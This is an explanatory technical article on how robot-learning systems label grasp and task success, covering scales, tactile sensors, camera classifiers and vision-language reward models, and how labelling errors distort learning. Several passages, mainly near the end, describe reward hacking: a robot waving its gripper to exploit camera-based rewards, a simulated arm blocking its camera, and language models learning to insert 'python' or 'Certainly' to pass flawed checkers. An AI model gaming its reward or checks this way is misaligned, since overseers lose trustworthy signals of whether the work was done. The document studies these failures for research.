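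The descriptions also served as a reward, but only in simulation. The reward was the similarity between the requested object and the one in the gripper, so a wrong object that looked similar could earn partial credit. Partial credit evidently did little harm here. The policy trained with this reward picked up the requested object 80.1% of the time when the objects were familiar, compared with 83.9% for a policy trained on the simulator's true labels. A policy that grasped anything it could reach got the right object 18.3% of the time. On new objects, the policy trained on similarity did better than the one trained on true labels, with 53.9% against 43.7%.

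On real robots, Jang and colleagues did not train the grasping policy further. They used the descriptions to find the requested object, moved the arm there and ran an existing policy that grasps whatever is nearest. The robot then compared a picture from its wrist camera with the picture of the requested object. If the similarity was below 0.7, it dropped what it was holding and tried again. It ended up with the right object 80.8% of the time for objects seen in training and 62.9% for new ones.

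The method still needs another detector to establish whether the robot picked anything up. Jang and colleagues suggest checking whether the gripper closed fully, so an error in that check can carry over into later steps. They show a case in which the detector labelled a failed grasp a success, and the system stored a picture with no object in it as a goal for the robot to look for. They do not report how often this happened.

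## Scales and tactile sensors

A scale can confirm that something left the bin and, if each object's weight is known, that it was probably the right object. Most electronic scales contain *load cells*, metal parts that bend very slightly under a force and convert the bending into an electrical signal. A program uses load cells under the bin to weigh it before the attempt and again after the lift, and records a success if the weight has dropped by more than a set threshold.

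By contrast, the load on a force sensor at the robot's wrist increases by the weight of whatever the gripper picks up.

Weight doesn't depend on width, colour or transparency, so a scale can detect many of the thin and clear objects that finger and camera checks miss. Light objects are harder to detect. Suppose an item weighs 5 grams, and noise shifts the measured difference in weight by up to 10 grams in either direction, with every value equally likely. An empty grasp then reads between -10 and 10 grams, and a successful one between -5 and 15. A threshold of 10 grams excludes every empty grasp but misses 75% of the successes. A threshold of 2.5 grams mislabels 37.5% of each.

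If the errors are independent, averaging 100 readings before the attempt and 100 after it cuts the spread of the noise to a tenth, and a threshold of 2.5 grams would almost never give a wrong label. But the robot has to wait for the readings, and averaging can't remove a lasting change, such as a cable that starts to pull on the bin halfway through the attempt. At the wrist, the arm's motion adds noise. A 1-kilogram gripper accelerating upwards at 0.1 metres per second squared adds as much force as a 10-gram object, so the arm should stop before the program takes a reading.

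A scale can also register a success when the robot picks up too much. Suppose each item weighs 50 grams, the threshold is 25 grams, and the robot lifts two items at once. The measured weight changes by 100 grams and the program records one success, which is a false positive if the task is to pick items one at a time. A program that knows the item's weight can reject the attempt by adding an upper limit of, say, 60 grams. It can't set this limit for unfamiliar objects, because two 50-gram items weigh the same as one 100-gram item.

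*Picking Bins Empty* (2026), a study of an industrial robot emptying bins of 50 identical parts, used the width of the gripper to label each attempt. In rare cases, one type of part came up tangled with others. The width check could not detect these double picks, and the researchers put the tangled parts back by hand. A scale would suit this task well because identical parts have a known weight.

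A scale under a bin can even record a successful grasp when the gripper is empty, because the bin also gets lighter if the arm knocks an object over the rim. A policy trained on this success label could in principle learn to sweep objects out of the bin, though this is an inference from the mechanism, not a reported case. A second scale at the destination would catch most of these errors.

### Weighing in practice

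*Fast Object Learning and Dual-arm Coordination for Cluttered Stowing, Picking, and Packing* (Schwarz, Lenz et al., 2018) describes a two-armed robot built for the 2017 Amazon Robotics Challenge, a warehouse-picking competition. The robot had a scale under each of its five picking and placing locations to detect when it picked up the wrong item or two items at once. The team's robot from the year before had sometimes grasped an item it had misidentified, which made its record of item locations wrong and led to further mistakes.

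After each lift, the program compared the weight that had left the container, $\Delta m$, with the expected weight of the item, $\hat{m}$. It accepted the item if they differed by less than 5 grams or 10% of the item's weight. Taking whichever tolerance is larger, the rule is

$$|\Delta m - \hat{m}| < \max(5\text{ g},\; 0.1\,\hat{m}).$$

Otherwise the robot dropped the item and counted a failure. This rule can miss errors with both heavy and light items. For a 500-gram item the tolerance is 50 grams, so the robot could pick up an extra 40-gram item without detecting it. For a 4-gram item, an empty gripper passes because its weight reading is only 4 grams off. A wrong object of similar weight would also pass.

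The mistakes that Schwarz and colleagues report were all false negatives. The evening before one of their runs, a short circuit destroyed the control computer. In the rush to reconfigure the system, the operators left it with the wrong item weights, and the robot discarded nearly everything it grasped. In the final, the robot picked up a thin-wire cup that was very hard to grasp, then dropped it because of an imprecise weighing. The scales had a nominal precision of 1 gram, but the team noticed problems with them late in the competition and thought these might have kept it from first place.

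The robot was not learning from these checks. If it had used them as its reward, the wrong item weights would have left it with almost no reward for real successes. Weighing also slowed the robot down, because its two arms had to take turns at a shared container so that the program could match each removed item to an arm.

Even when a bin sits on a scale, a person may label each grasp as a success or failure. In *Learning ambidextrous robot grasping policies*, Mahler, Matl and colleagues (2019) tested Dex-Net 4.0, which chooses between a suction cup and a two-fingered gripper. The bin stood on load cells with a resolution of about 5 grams, but a human operator labelled each attempt. The operator counted an attempt as a success only if the robot carried exactly one object to a receptacle, so a double pick was a failure. The researchers warn that some human labelling errors may remain in their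 data, despite their efforts to remove them.

*Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger system, which sorts up to 5 million packages a day at Amazon. The researchers trained a model on about 394,000 picks to predict which pick would succeed. They distinguish a *holding failure*, such as a dropped package, from a *multi-pick failure*, in which the robot moves more than one package at once. But they call the recorded outcomes ground truth without explaining which sensor produced them. Their main measure of failure on the robots is the share of picks that fail to transfer a package, and it is unclear whether transferring two packages together would count as a failure.

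In a test of about 180,000 picks, the learned model raised the recorded success rate from 95.02% to 96.20%. Labelling errors could have created that gain only if they affected the two methods differently, for example if the detector wrongly passed about one percentage point more of the learned model's picks than of the other method's.

There appear to be no published error rates for weight-based success labels. Schwarz and colleagues describe individual mistakes, but neither they nor the Dex-Net and Amazon papers report how often weighing produced the wrong label.

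### Pouring and scooping

For a task such as pouring 100 grams of rice, weight measures the result directly, and the designer decides how large an error still counts as success. *RoboCAP* (2024) describes a gripper that uses changes in electrical capacitance to estimate the weight poured from a container. Over 200 pours with targets from 50 to 125 grams, the mean error was 2.3 grams. Clarke, Rhodes and colleagues (2018) estimated the amount from sound in *Learning Audio Feedback for Estimating Amount and Flow of Granular Material*. Their root-mean-square error for pouring was 2.8 grams, averaged over five materials.

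The number of wrong labels these errors would cause depends on the tolerance. Suppose a robot judged its own pours using an estimate with a 2.8-gram error, and the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero. If a pour had to be within 2 grams of the target, the robot would reject about 48% of pours that were exactly right. With a tolerance of 10 grams, it would reject fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them.

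A robot that scoops from a pile could similarly use the forces at its wrist. *Physical-Touch Observability from Wrist Wrench in Granular Scooping* (2026) uses those forces to predict the volume collected, and includes controls to test whether the prediction depends on matching each motion with the material's response to it.

### Labels from touch sensors

A touch sensor in the fingertip detects contact directly. GelSight, a widely used design, has a soft gel pad with a reflective coating and a small camera behind it. Coloured lights shine on the gel from different directions, so when an object presses into the surface, the dent shows up in the camera image. The dent depends mainly on the object's shape and how hard the fingers squeeze, so a 5-gram item that a noisy scale would miss can still leave a clear mark.

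To produce a success label, the robot lifts the object, waits, and takes a picture of each gel. A *classifier*, a model trained to sort inputs into categories, then detects whether something is still touching the finger. *More Than a Feeling* (Calandra, Owens and colleagues, 2018) used this method to label about 6,450 attempts with 65 objects. A depth camera located the object, and the robot closed two fingers on it at a partly random position and with a random force, so that the data included firm grips, slips and grips that were too weak. The robot then tried to lift the object and waited 4 seconds. If the object was still in its grip, the robot set it down in a new place and started again.

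Each finger had its own copy of the classifier, which examined the gel. The researchers first trained the classifier on data they had collected by hand, then repeatedly improved it using automatically collected attempts that they had labelled. They also hand-labelled a small set of borderline attempts, such as those where neither sensor gave a confident result after the lift, and corrected the rare labels that looked wrong on inspection. They don't report how many labels they changed or how many errors remained.

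Calandra and colleagues expanded the attempts into 18,070 training examples, nearly three per attempt. For instance, if the robot was already holding an object, they added an example in which the next action was to keep the gripper where it was. This produced more training data from each slow robot attempt, but one wrong label could end up in more than one example, as in Levine and colleagues' project.

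Nakahara and Calandra (2025), in *Learning Gentle Grasping Using Vision, Sound, and Touch*, used a robot hand with touch sensors on its fingertips to pick up a soft toy that makes a noise when squeezed too hard. They gave each of the 1,500 attempts two labels. A grip counted as gentle if the sound recorded by a microphone stayed below a threshold, and as stable if the toy stayed between the fingers for 4 seconds after the lift.

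The stability label came from the positions of the fingertips, which the program calculated from the hand's joint angles, and not from the touch images. The researchers used *logistic regression*, a simple method that turns measurements into a probability. With a single fingertip displacement $d$, it has the form

$$p(\text{held}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 d)}},$$

where the program learns $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ from labelled attempts. The probability crosses one half at $d = -\beta_0/\beta_1$, so in this simple case the method amounts to a finger-gap check with a learned threshold. The researchers trained it on labelled examples, kept updating it as more data came in, and corrected some labels by hand after inspecting the attempts. The experiment used only one toy. A thinner object would leave the fingers in different positions, and the model would probably need new examples.

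| | Gentle | Not gentle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 364 | 385 | 749 |
| Not stable | 609 | 142 | 751 |

The two labels have to be used together. Of the 751 attempts that failed to hold the toy, 609 counted as gentle, since a hand that barely touches the toy makes no noise. A robot rewarded only for silence could get a perfect score by leaving the toy on the table. To avoid this, Nakahara and Calandra considered only grips whose predicted chance of being gentle was high enough, then chose the one with the highest predicted chance of holding the toy.

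### Contact without a secure hold

A touch sensor responds to contact with anything, so a fingertip pressed against the table or against the other finger of an empty gripper can produce the same signal as one pressed against a block. Taking the reading well above the table rules out the table but not the other finger. A sensor that outputs only "touch" or "no touch" can't distinguish that finger from a held object. A gel image often could, because a flat fingertip should leave a different imprint from a screwdriver handle, but the classifier would need examples of both. A touch reading also can't reliably show how many objects the gripper holds, so a double pick may pass here as it does on a scale.

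Touch sensors also change with use. Calandra and colleagues replaced their gels several times because of wear. Every gel was slightly different, and the images from a single gel could change significantly as its surface wore down. A new gel initially made their grasping models perform worse, but this effect largely disappeared after the team had collected data with several gels. These results are for the models that predicted grasp success, but the classifier that produced the labels used images from the same gels. A permanent dent, for example, might cause it to detect an object even when the gripper is empty.

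Subtracting an earlier image can partly correct for slow drift. Both gel-based studies subtracted an image taken before contact from the one taken during contact, then passed the result to their prediction models. This should remove marks that were already there. A success detector could do the same, as long as the fingers are empty when it takes the first image.

Even an accurate contact reading leaves open how secure the grip is. A pen can hang from the fingertips for 4 seconds and fall when the arm moves. Hogan, Bauza and colleagues (2018), in *Tactile Regrasp*, tested for this by shaking the gripper for up to 4 seconds. They gave each grasp a score that depended on when the object fell:

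$$q = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it fell before the shaking began} \\ 0.5\,t/4 & \text{if it fell after } t \text{ seconds of shaking} \\ 1 & \text{if it did not fall.} \end{cases}$$

An object that fell after 3 seconds scored 0.375. The score jumps from 0.5 to 1 at the end to clearly separate grips that nearly held from grips that did. Load cells under the bins detected when the robot touched a bin, which the team considered crucial for running the arm safely without supervision.

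Hogan and colleagues then trained a network to predict the score from touch images taken just before the lift. With scores above 0.5 counted as successes, the network was right 85% of the time on familiar objects and 75% on new ones. Heavy objects were especially difficult, because a small change in where the fingers closed could determine whether the object fell but hardly changed the touch images. A label based on contact at that moment would have been the same for a grip that held the object and one that dropped it. Using the predictions to adjust the grip before lifting still raised the robot's average success rate on eight new objects from about 50% to 73%.

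### Touch readings as reward

A robot can also learn directly from a touch reading, without a classifier. In *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration*, Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues (2020) gave a real robot arm a reward of 1 if its touch sensor was on while the gripper was 15 centimetres above the table, and 0 otherwise. The robot did not know how to grasp at first, so it would almost never have earned this reward by chance. The researchers therefore added simpler practice goals, each with its own reward and policy. Two were to turn the touch sensor on and to turn it off, and four were to move the block's colour in a given direction across the camera images.

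For a goal such as turning the touch sensor on, the reward was

$$r = 1 - \frac{|z-\hat{z}|}{z_{\max}-z_{\min}},$$

where $z$ is the sensor reading and $\hat{z}$ the desired one. With a sensor that reads 0 or 1, this gives a reward of 1 at every step with contact. It doesn't matter what the finger touches, so pressing on the side of the basket could satisfy the practice goal. That does little harm, because the practice goals exist only to make the robot try things.

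The robot began by pushing the block around. It then learned to move the block to the sides of the basket, where it received its first touch rewards, and soon learned to grasp and lift. It lifted the block reliably after about 9,000 attempts, or six days of training.

If the touch sensor switched on when two empty fingers met, the robot could have collected the full main reward by raising its gripper and closing it on nothing. That would have been much easier to learn than lifting a block. Hertweck and colleagues report lifting instead, so the sensor probably didn't respond that way, or the robot never discovered that it did. A second experiment also suggests that the robot was lifting objects. When the researchers replaced the object with one of a different colour or shape, the robot's reward dropped until it had learned to lift the new one, whereas closing an empty gripper would have worked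 equally well whatever was in the basket. The researchers did not publish a count of false successes, so some may have occurred occasionally.

Hertweck and colleagues saw a robot exploit the practice rewards that used camera images, apparently in simulation. These rewards depended on how a reading had changed since the previous step. Normally, a change in the wrong direction brought a penalty equal to the reward for a change in the right direction, so moving the reading back and forth gave no net reward. When the researchers removed the penalty, the robot learned to wave its gripper in front of the camera, hiding and revealing the block, and got a reward each time the reading moved the right way.

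Rewards for touch can have the same weakness. *AcTExplore* (2023) trains a robot finger to explore an object's surface, with a reward for the area in contact. Its designers foresaw that the finger could leave the surface, return and earn a reward for touching the object again. They therefore penalized each use of the robot's action for recovering contact. They can control how long the finger spends away from the surface by adjusting the size of the penalty.

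## Success detectors trained on camera images

To detect whether a robot has put a toy carrot on a plate, researchers train a classifier on photographs that people have labelled, because a person can usually tell from a photograph. Success depends on how the carrot and plate are arranged, and no single sensor reading corresponds to that. After the robot lets go, its fingers are open and its touch sensors read nothing, whether the carrot landed on the plate or the table. A scale under the plate would register the carrot even if it were leaning on the rim with one end on the table. Image subtraction would detect a change, but not where the carrot ended up.

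The classifier is a neural network that turns an image into a probability $p$ that the task is complete. The program records a success if $p$ is above a threshold, often 0.5. The usual training method adjusts the network to reduce the average of

$$-\big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

over the labelled images, where $y$ is the person's label, 1 or 0. A picture of a success adds 0.11 to the sum if the network rates it at 0.9, and 2.30 if the network rates it at 0.1, so training mostly corrects confident mistakes. But the network can use anything that differs between the two sets of pictures. If a person's hand appears in every success and in no failure, a network that detects hands will score perfectly in training and be useless on the robot.

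### How MT-Opt trained its detector

*MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) describes this method in unusual detail. In the project, a Google successor to QT-Opt, seven robot arms made nearly 800,000 attempts over 16 months. The evaluation covered 12 tasks with plastic food and a divided plate. One task was to lift any object, seven were to lift a particular kind, such as a carrot or a sausage, and four were to place an object anywhere on the plate or in one of its three sections.

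A single network scored attempts at all of these tasks. It received the task's number and the final images of an attempt, and its output became the policy's reward. This works only if the final images show whether the task succeeded. If a robot knocked over a glass on its way to the plate and the glass ended up out of view, the attempt would still pass.

The first training images came from people rather than robots. For about 30 minutes per task, a person recorded pairs of short videos with three cameras. The task was complete in every frame of one video, for example because there was always something on the plate, and in no frame of the other. The person only had to show the outcome, not how a robot should reach it. Between pairs, the person changed the lighting, objects and background. Hands and clutter appeared in both videos of a pair, so their presence didn't indicate whether the task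 was complete.

The failure examples included near-misses, such as food lying next to the plate. If every failure had shown an empty table, the network could have learned to detect food anywhere in the picture. It would then have counted a carrot that landed beside the plate as a success, and a half-trained policy is likely to make that mistake.

The team then trained a policy with this detector, ran it on the robots, labelled the final images and trained the detector again. They repeated this cycle because the robots reached situations nobody had staged and because the lighting and surroundings changed. They ended up with about 5,000 labelled images per task. Some of those labels required no human work, since a picture of a lifted carrot automatically counts as a success for lifting any object and a failure for lifting a banana. The software also cropped, rotated and brightened the training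 images and added artificial shadows, so that the network would depend less on framing, orientation and lighting.

The detector used three cameras because people often could not tell from one view whether an attempt had succeeded. More training would not have helped when, from a single view, a carrot on the plate looked identical to one just behind the plate. The over-the-shoulder camera also supplied images to the policy, while the two side cameras supplied images only to the detector.

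### MT-Opt's error rates

Kalashnikov and colleagues tested the detector on images from one robot, all of which they had kept out of training. This is stricter than holding out a random fifth of the images, which would let the network train on many pictures from the same robot and cameras used in the test. The last column below shows how often each detector wrongly accepted outcomes from other tasks.

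| Task | Successes in test | Failures in test | False negatives | False positives | False positives on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lift-any | 7,395 | 8,672 | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| lift-banana | 510 | 5,745 | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| lift-bottle | 430 | 6,042 | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| lift-sausage | 461 | 6,011 | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| lift-milk | 158 | 6,314 | 7% | 0% | 9% |
| lift-box | 487 | 5,980 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
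| lift-can | 270 | 6,197 | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| lift-carrot | 911 | 5,570 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| place-any | 1,363 | 1,724 | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| place-bottom | 693 | 2,200 | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| place-top-left | 346 | 2,549 | 10% | 0% | 8% |
| place-top-right | 312 | 2,585 | 4% | 0% | 5% |

For a task's own attempts, the false positive rate never exceeded 2%. The false negative rate varied more, from 0% for lift-carrot to 10% for place-top-left. The worst results tended to be on tasks with few successes, so the detector may have had too few examples of success. Those results also come from small samples, since 7% of 158 milk lifts is only about 11 images.

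The rates reported as 0% may not be exactly zero, because 0.4% also rounds to 0%. For lift-milk, a rate of 0.4% would mean about 25 false successes, compared with about 147 real ones that the detector recognized, so a small error rate can matter a great deal when real successes are rare. The test also covers only one unfamiliar robot, which had the same type of arm, bins and camera arrangement as the others, so the results are weak evidence of how the detector would perform in somebody's kitchen.

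### Confusion between tasks

The 9% for lift-milk comes from mistakes about which object was lifted. In most systems, these mistakes would affect only attempts at the milk task, but MT-Opt also used each attempt to train the policy on other, similar tasks. If the robot tried to lift any object and lifted a sausage, the detector could label the attempt a success for lift-sausage and a failure for lift-banana.

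This sharing was very useful. Attempts to lift a sausage had produced only 800 successes, but the robots had lifted another 11,200 sausages while trying to lift anything at all. A policy trained on all of these successes, plus 4,600 failed attempts to lift a sausage, succeeded 3% of the time. The full MT-Opt policy had the same sausage successes and also learned from failures borrowed from other tasks, and it succeeded 39% of the time. Kalashnikov and colleagues attribute much of the gain to those extra failures, many of which were good grasps of the wrong object. (The full policy also trained on 11 other tasks, so the failures may not explain all of it.)

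A carrot lift is a useful negative example for the lift-milk task because the robot makes the right motion with the wrong object. If the detector labels it a milk lift, the policy loses that negative example and is instead rewarded for picking up a carrot. At a 9% error rate, 1,000 carrot lifts would produce 90 false milk successes. Because milk lifts were rare, these could make up a large share of the task's successes. MT-Opt also kept the proportion of successes in each training batch constant, so it reused the few available successes many times, including any false ones.

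Kalashnikov and colleagues warn that such errors would lead to poor performance, but they don't report an experiment that measures their effect. The policy succeeded at lift-milk 51% of the time and at lift-box only 29%, even though the lift-box detector confused tasks much less often. Differences in task difficulty and the amount of data could easily hide the effect of labelling errors. The success rates may also include some of those errors because, according to the paper, the success detector graded attempts during evaluation too.

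### A classifier from five minutes of data

A laboratory with one robot can use a much smaller version of the same method. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which trains a separate policy for each task, usually in 1 to 2.5 hours. Its tasks include inserting a memory card into a motherboard and flipping an object in a pan.

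A person steers the robot through the task about ten times, which takes around five minutes and typically gives 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on these images then supplies the reward. For tasks that involve grasping, the reward is also reduced slightly each time the robot opens or closes its gripper, to discourage needless movements. While the policy trains, a person watches and can take over the arm with a hand controller, often at first and less as the policy improves. Taking over doesn't change how the classifier labels what the robot does, but the person watching can notice a reward given at the wrong moment.

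Luo and colleagues report that the classifier generally reaches an accuracy above 95% on test images. If those images have the same mix as the training set, a classifier that always answered "failure" would already score 83%, so the figure leaves room for many errors of one kind. It also applies to single images, whereas this classifier judges the robot's current state throughout an attempt. At the rate at which the team collected its data, an attempt of 10 seconds has about 120 images. If the classifier wrongly passed 1% of failure images, and these errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success in a failed attempt would be

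$$1 - 0.99^{120} \approx 70\%.$$

Neighbouring images look nearly the same, so the errors would cluster and the true chance would be lower. Still, a detector that checks every image needs a much lower false positive rate than MT-Opt's detector, which checked only the end of each attempt.

Here too, when the classifier passes failures or misses successes, the team collects more examples of those situations and retrains it. The computer also booted up after the robot had assembled the motherboard, a test that did not depend on the classifier. Researchers still compare newer methods with this system. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, does so on five real-robot tasks.

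A classifier trained in one setting can fail badly when the setting changes. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, measured this with a robot that inserted and removed gears of three sizes. They trained one classifier for each of the six tasks, using about 100,000 recorded attempts from a camera at the front of the basket, and then tested the classifiers on images from a camera at the back. They reported *balanced accuracy*, the average of two rates:

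$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{successes labelled success}}{\text{all successes}} + \frac{\text{failures labelled failure}}{\text{all failures}}\right).$$

A detector that gives the same answer every time scores 50% on this measure, however rare successes are. With the front camera, the six classifiers scored between 97.3% and 99.1%, but that test included the training data, which inflated the scores. With the back camera, they scored between 50.9% and 85.8%, and the classifier for inserting the large gear fell from 99.1% to 50.9%. With the front camera, putting a few irrelevant objects in the basket lowered the scores by 4 to 27 percentage points.

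Du and colleagues also tested a *vision-language model*, a network trained on large amounts of images and text, after training it further on the same gear recordings. With the front camera, its accuracy was 82.1% to 96.0%, lower than that of the separate classifiers, but moving to the back camera reduced it by less than 8 percentage points on every task.

### Scoring any task from an instruction

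More recent projects try to avoid training a new classifier for every task by training one general reward model. The model takes a video of an attempt and a written instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", and scores how well the robot followed the instruction. Failures to train on are hard to find because most public recordings of robots show successful demonstrations.

*RoboReward* describes two ways to turn videos of successful attempts into examples of failure. One is to keep the video and change the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a complete failure if the new instruction is to clean the pot, and a partial success if it is to put the pepper on a shelf. The other is to cut the video off before the robot finishes. The researchers trained two vision-language models on about 45,000 scored attempts, including these examples and natural successes and failures.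 The scores run from 1 for no progress to 5 for a perfect result.

They then compared 22 models on 2,831 recordings from real robots, after a person had checked each score. The measure was the average distance between the model's score $\hat{r}_i$ and the correct one $r_i$:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat{r}_i - r_i|.$$

The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.665 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was close behind at 0.691, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was at 0.906, and the worst model was at 1.607. These averages can hide serious mistakes. An average error of 0.665 could mean that two thirds of the scores are off by one point, or that one attempt in six gets a 5 when it deserves a 1.

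Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to an attempt that left a drawer closed. When the researchers asked for a description of the video, the model generated one in which the gripper's fingers closed around the handle and dragged the whole box backwards. It had recognized the objects correctly, but *RoboReward* suggests that it inferred the rest from what usually happens when a gripper approaches a handle.

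Accuracy also varied greatly between robots. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.1 points on one set of pick-and-place recordings, but by 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot handling towels. A low average error is therefore a poor guide to the model's accuracy on a new robot.

It's also unclear how much training on manufactured failures helps a model judge real ones. When the smaller RoboReward model was trained without them, its error on the whole test rose from 0.845 to 1.450. But on the part of the test with naturally occurring failures, its error was 0.797 without them and 0.806 with them. The researchers conclude that manufactured failures help a model cope with a wider range of robots and scenes, since the natural failures all came from one type of robot. That may be right, but most of the other failures in the test were manufactured the same way as the training ones, so the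 model may partly have learned to recognize the method.

An independent test supports the less favourable reading. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, in which three quarters of the failures had happened naturally. They asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is roughly one wrong answer in four. The larger RoboReward model scored 0.62. On its own benchmark, training had cut its error from the 0.892 of the general model it was built from, but here it did worse than that general model, as did the other four specialist detectors. (RoboReward gives scores from 1 to 5, so its result also depends on which scores count as a success.)

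The models' performance depended more on the type of evidence than on the type of robot. They did very well when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved. When the outcome depended on contact, such as whether a part had gone fully into its slot, they scored close to chance, and none scored above 0.60 on such assembly tasks. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success", and giving them more time to reason did not correct this. Cropping the video to the area that determined the outcome helped, but raised the best model's score by only about 2 points.

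*Robometer* (2026) found a similar bias in GPT-5 mini, the runner-up on RoboReward's benchmark. In a test on an unfamiliar set of recordings, GPT-5 mini labelled most failed and poorly executed attempts as successes. The smaller RoboReward model caught more of the failures but often confused poor execution with success.

### Poor and unsafe executions

A yes-or-no label doesn't record how well a robot did a task, so a robot can hit a bowl with a lid before putting the lid on the table and still be marked successful. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested whether reward models penalize this kind of behaviour. They used videos of real robots making several attempts at the same task, with each attempt scored by people from 0 to 100. For every pair of attempts with different scores, they checked whether the reward model preferred the one people had scored higher. Guessing would match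 people's preferences 50% of the time.

One study tested three models: ReWind, which learns from altered recordings of successes; GVL, which prompts GPT-5 to score each frame; and Dopamine, a vision-language model trained to estimate progress. On picking up and placing objects, the three agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to 52–62% for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard.

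The models tended to err by scoring attempts too high. In one video, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising. In another, a robot spilled nuts outside the plate while pouring them, and two of the models still rewarded it for progress. Tian and colleagues argue that models trained mostly on successes learn to detect movement towards the goal, which usually accompanies success, but have few examples from which to learn what makes an attempt unacceptable.

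To test this explanation, they showed GVL examples of failures before asking it to score a new attempt. Written descriptions of typical failures made almost no difference. Adding images from real failures improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where the mistakes were easy to see. For pouring and tool use, agreement improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a score for each moment of the failed attempt. Those scores let the model connect the drop in reward with the moment of failure, such as when the robot dropped the wiper. The examples came from the same tasks as the attempts it scored, so the gain might be smaller for a task with no recorded failures.

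An alternative explanation is that cameras miss necessary information, such as force and touch. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these attempts without measuring either. This is convincing for spilled nuts and a lid that hits a bowl, which are plainly visible, but less so for a connector that stops a millimetre short of its socket, which the video may not show. MT-Opt had the same problem of missing visual information with a single camera, and solved it by adding two more views.

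## What labelling errors do to learning

A learning algorithm has only the labels to work with, so over many attempts it favours the behaviour with the highest average label. For a behaviour that truly succeeds with probability $p$, and a detector with false positive rate $a$ and false negative rate $b$, the expected label is, as before,

$$a + (1-a-b)p.$$

If the errors are uniform, meaning that $a$ and $b$ are the same for every behaviour, labelling multiplies the difference between two behaviours' success rates by the slope of this line, $1-a-b$. Suppose a robot has two ways of gripping a carrot, with true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5. With $a=0.02$ and $b=0.05$, their average labels are 0.578 and 0.485. The better grip still scores higher, and the gap shrinks only from 0.1 to 0.093.

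If $a+b=1$, the line is flat and the labels contain no information. If $a+b>1$, the line slopes downward, so worse behaviours score higher. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rate or Fate?* with a language model that learned to write Python programs. They corrupted the pass-or-fail verdicts on its programs, and its accuracy rose when the slope was positive and fell when it was negative. In their mathematical model of training, errors that leave the slope positive slow learning but don't change the accuracy it eventually reaches.

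The delay can add months of data collection on a robot. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) studies a method that uses the known error rates to correct each reward. For a simple form of Q-learning, the family of algorithms that includes QT-Opt, the paper proves an upper bound on the number of samples needed. The bound grows in proportion to $1/(1-a-b)^2$, which is a factor of 1.16 for the detector above. With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.3$ the factor is 4, and if data collection grew by the same factor, QT-Opt's four months would become sixteen.

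Real training can be less predictable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of language models, reports that one model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 76% without flips. Another model collapsed with 30% flipped, where the formula still gives a slope of 0.4 and predicts only slower learning.

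Uniform errors can also change which behaviour is best if the reward contains more than a yes-or-no label. QT-Opt subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each step. Suppose two extra steps to adjust the grip reduce the reward by 0.10 and raise the true success rate by 0.105. The adjustment is worthwhile if the labels are perfect, but with a slope of 0.93 it raises the average label by only 0.098, so the policy gets more reward by skipping it.

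Graded scores have a similar problem. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) points out that errors which depend only on the true reward can still change which policy scores best. On a five-point scale, a policy that always earns a 3 is worse than one that earns a 5 on 60% of attempts and a 1 on the rest, which averages 3.4. If the detector reads every 3 as a 4, the worse policy averages 4 and appears better.

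### Behaviours that fool the detector

The error rates $a$ and $b$ can also depend on the behaviour. If the same robot can hold its gripper in a position that accomplishes nothing but makes the sensor register success 70% of the time, that behaviour has a true success rate of 0 and an average label of 0.70, which is higher than the 0.578 of the best real behaviour. The error is exploitable until a real behaviour scores higher, which requires it to succeed more than 73% of the time, since $(0.70-0.02)/0.93 = 0.73$.

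*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2020) describes a simulated arm with a learned reward. In a task to lift a toy banana, the reward stayed high after the arm dropped it, as long as the gripper was outside the camera's view. In a block-stacking task, the arm earned reward by obstructing the camera.

An average error rate measured before training gives little warning of this. Suppose the useless gripper position accounts for 1% of failed attempts at first, and the detector passes 2% of all other failures. The overall false positive rate is then

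$$0.01 \times 0.70 + 0.99 \times 0.02 \approx 2.7\%.$$

Hardly anyone would reject a detector for having a false positive rate of 2.7% instead of 2%. But suppose the detector mistakes one kind of failure for success 70% of the time. If training makes every failure that kind, the false positive rate rises to 70%, even though the detector has not changed.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in a controlled experiment. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added known flaws to an otherwise perfect checker. In one version, the checker passed any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write something resembling a program, followed by an arbitrary number as its output. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with the correct checker.

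When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model began its answer with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every answer earned full reward, so the labels no longer distinguished correct sums from incorrect ones.

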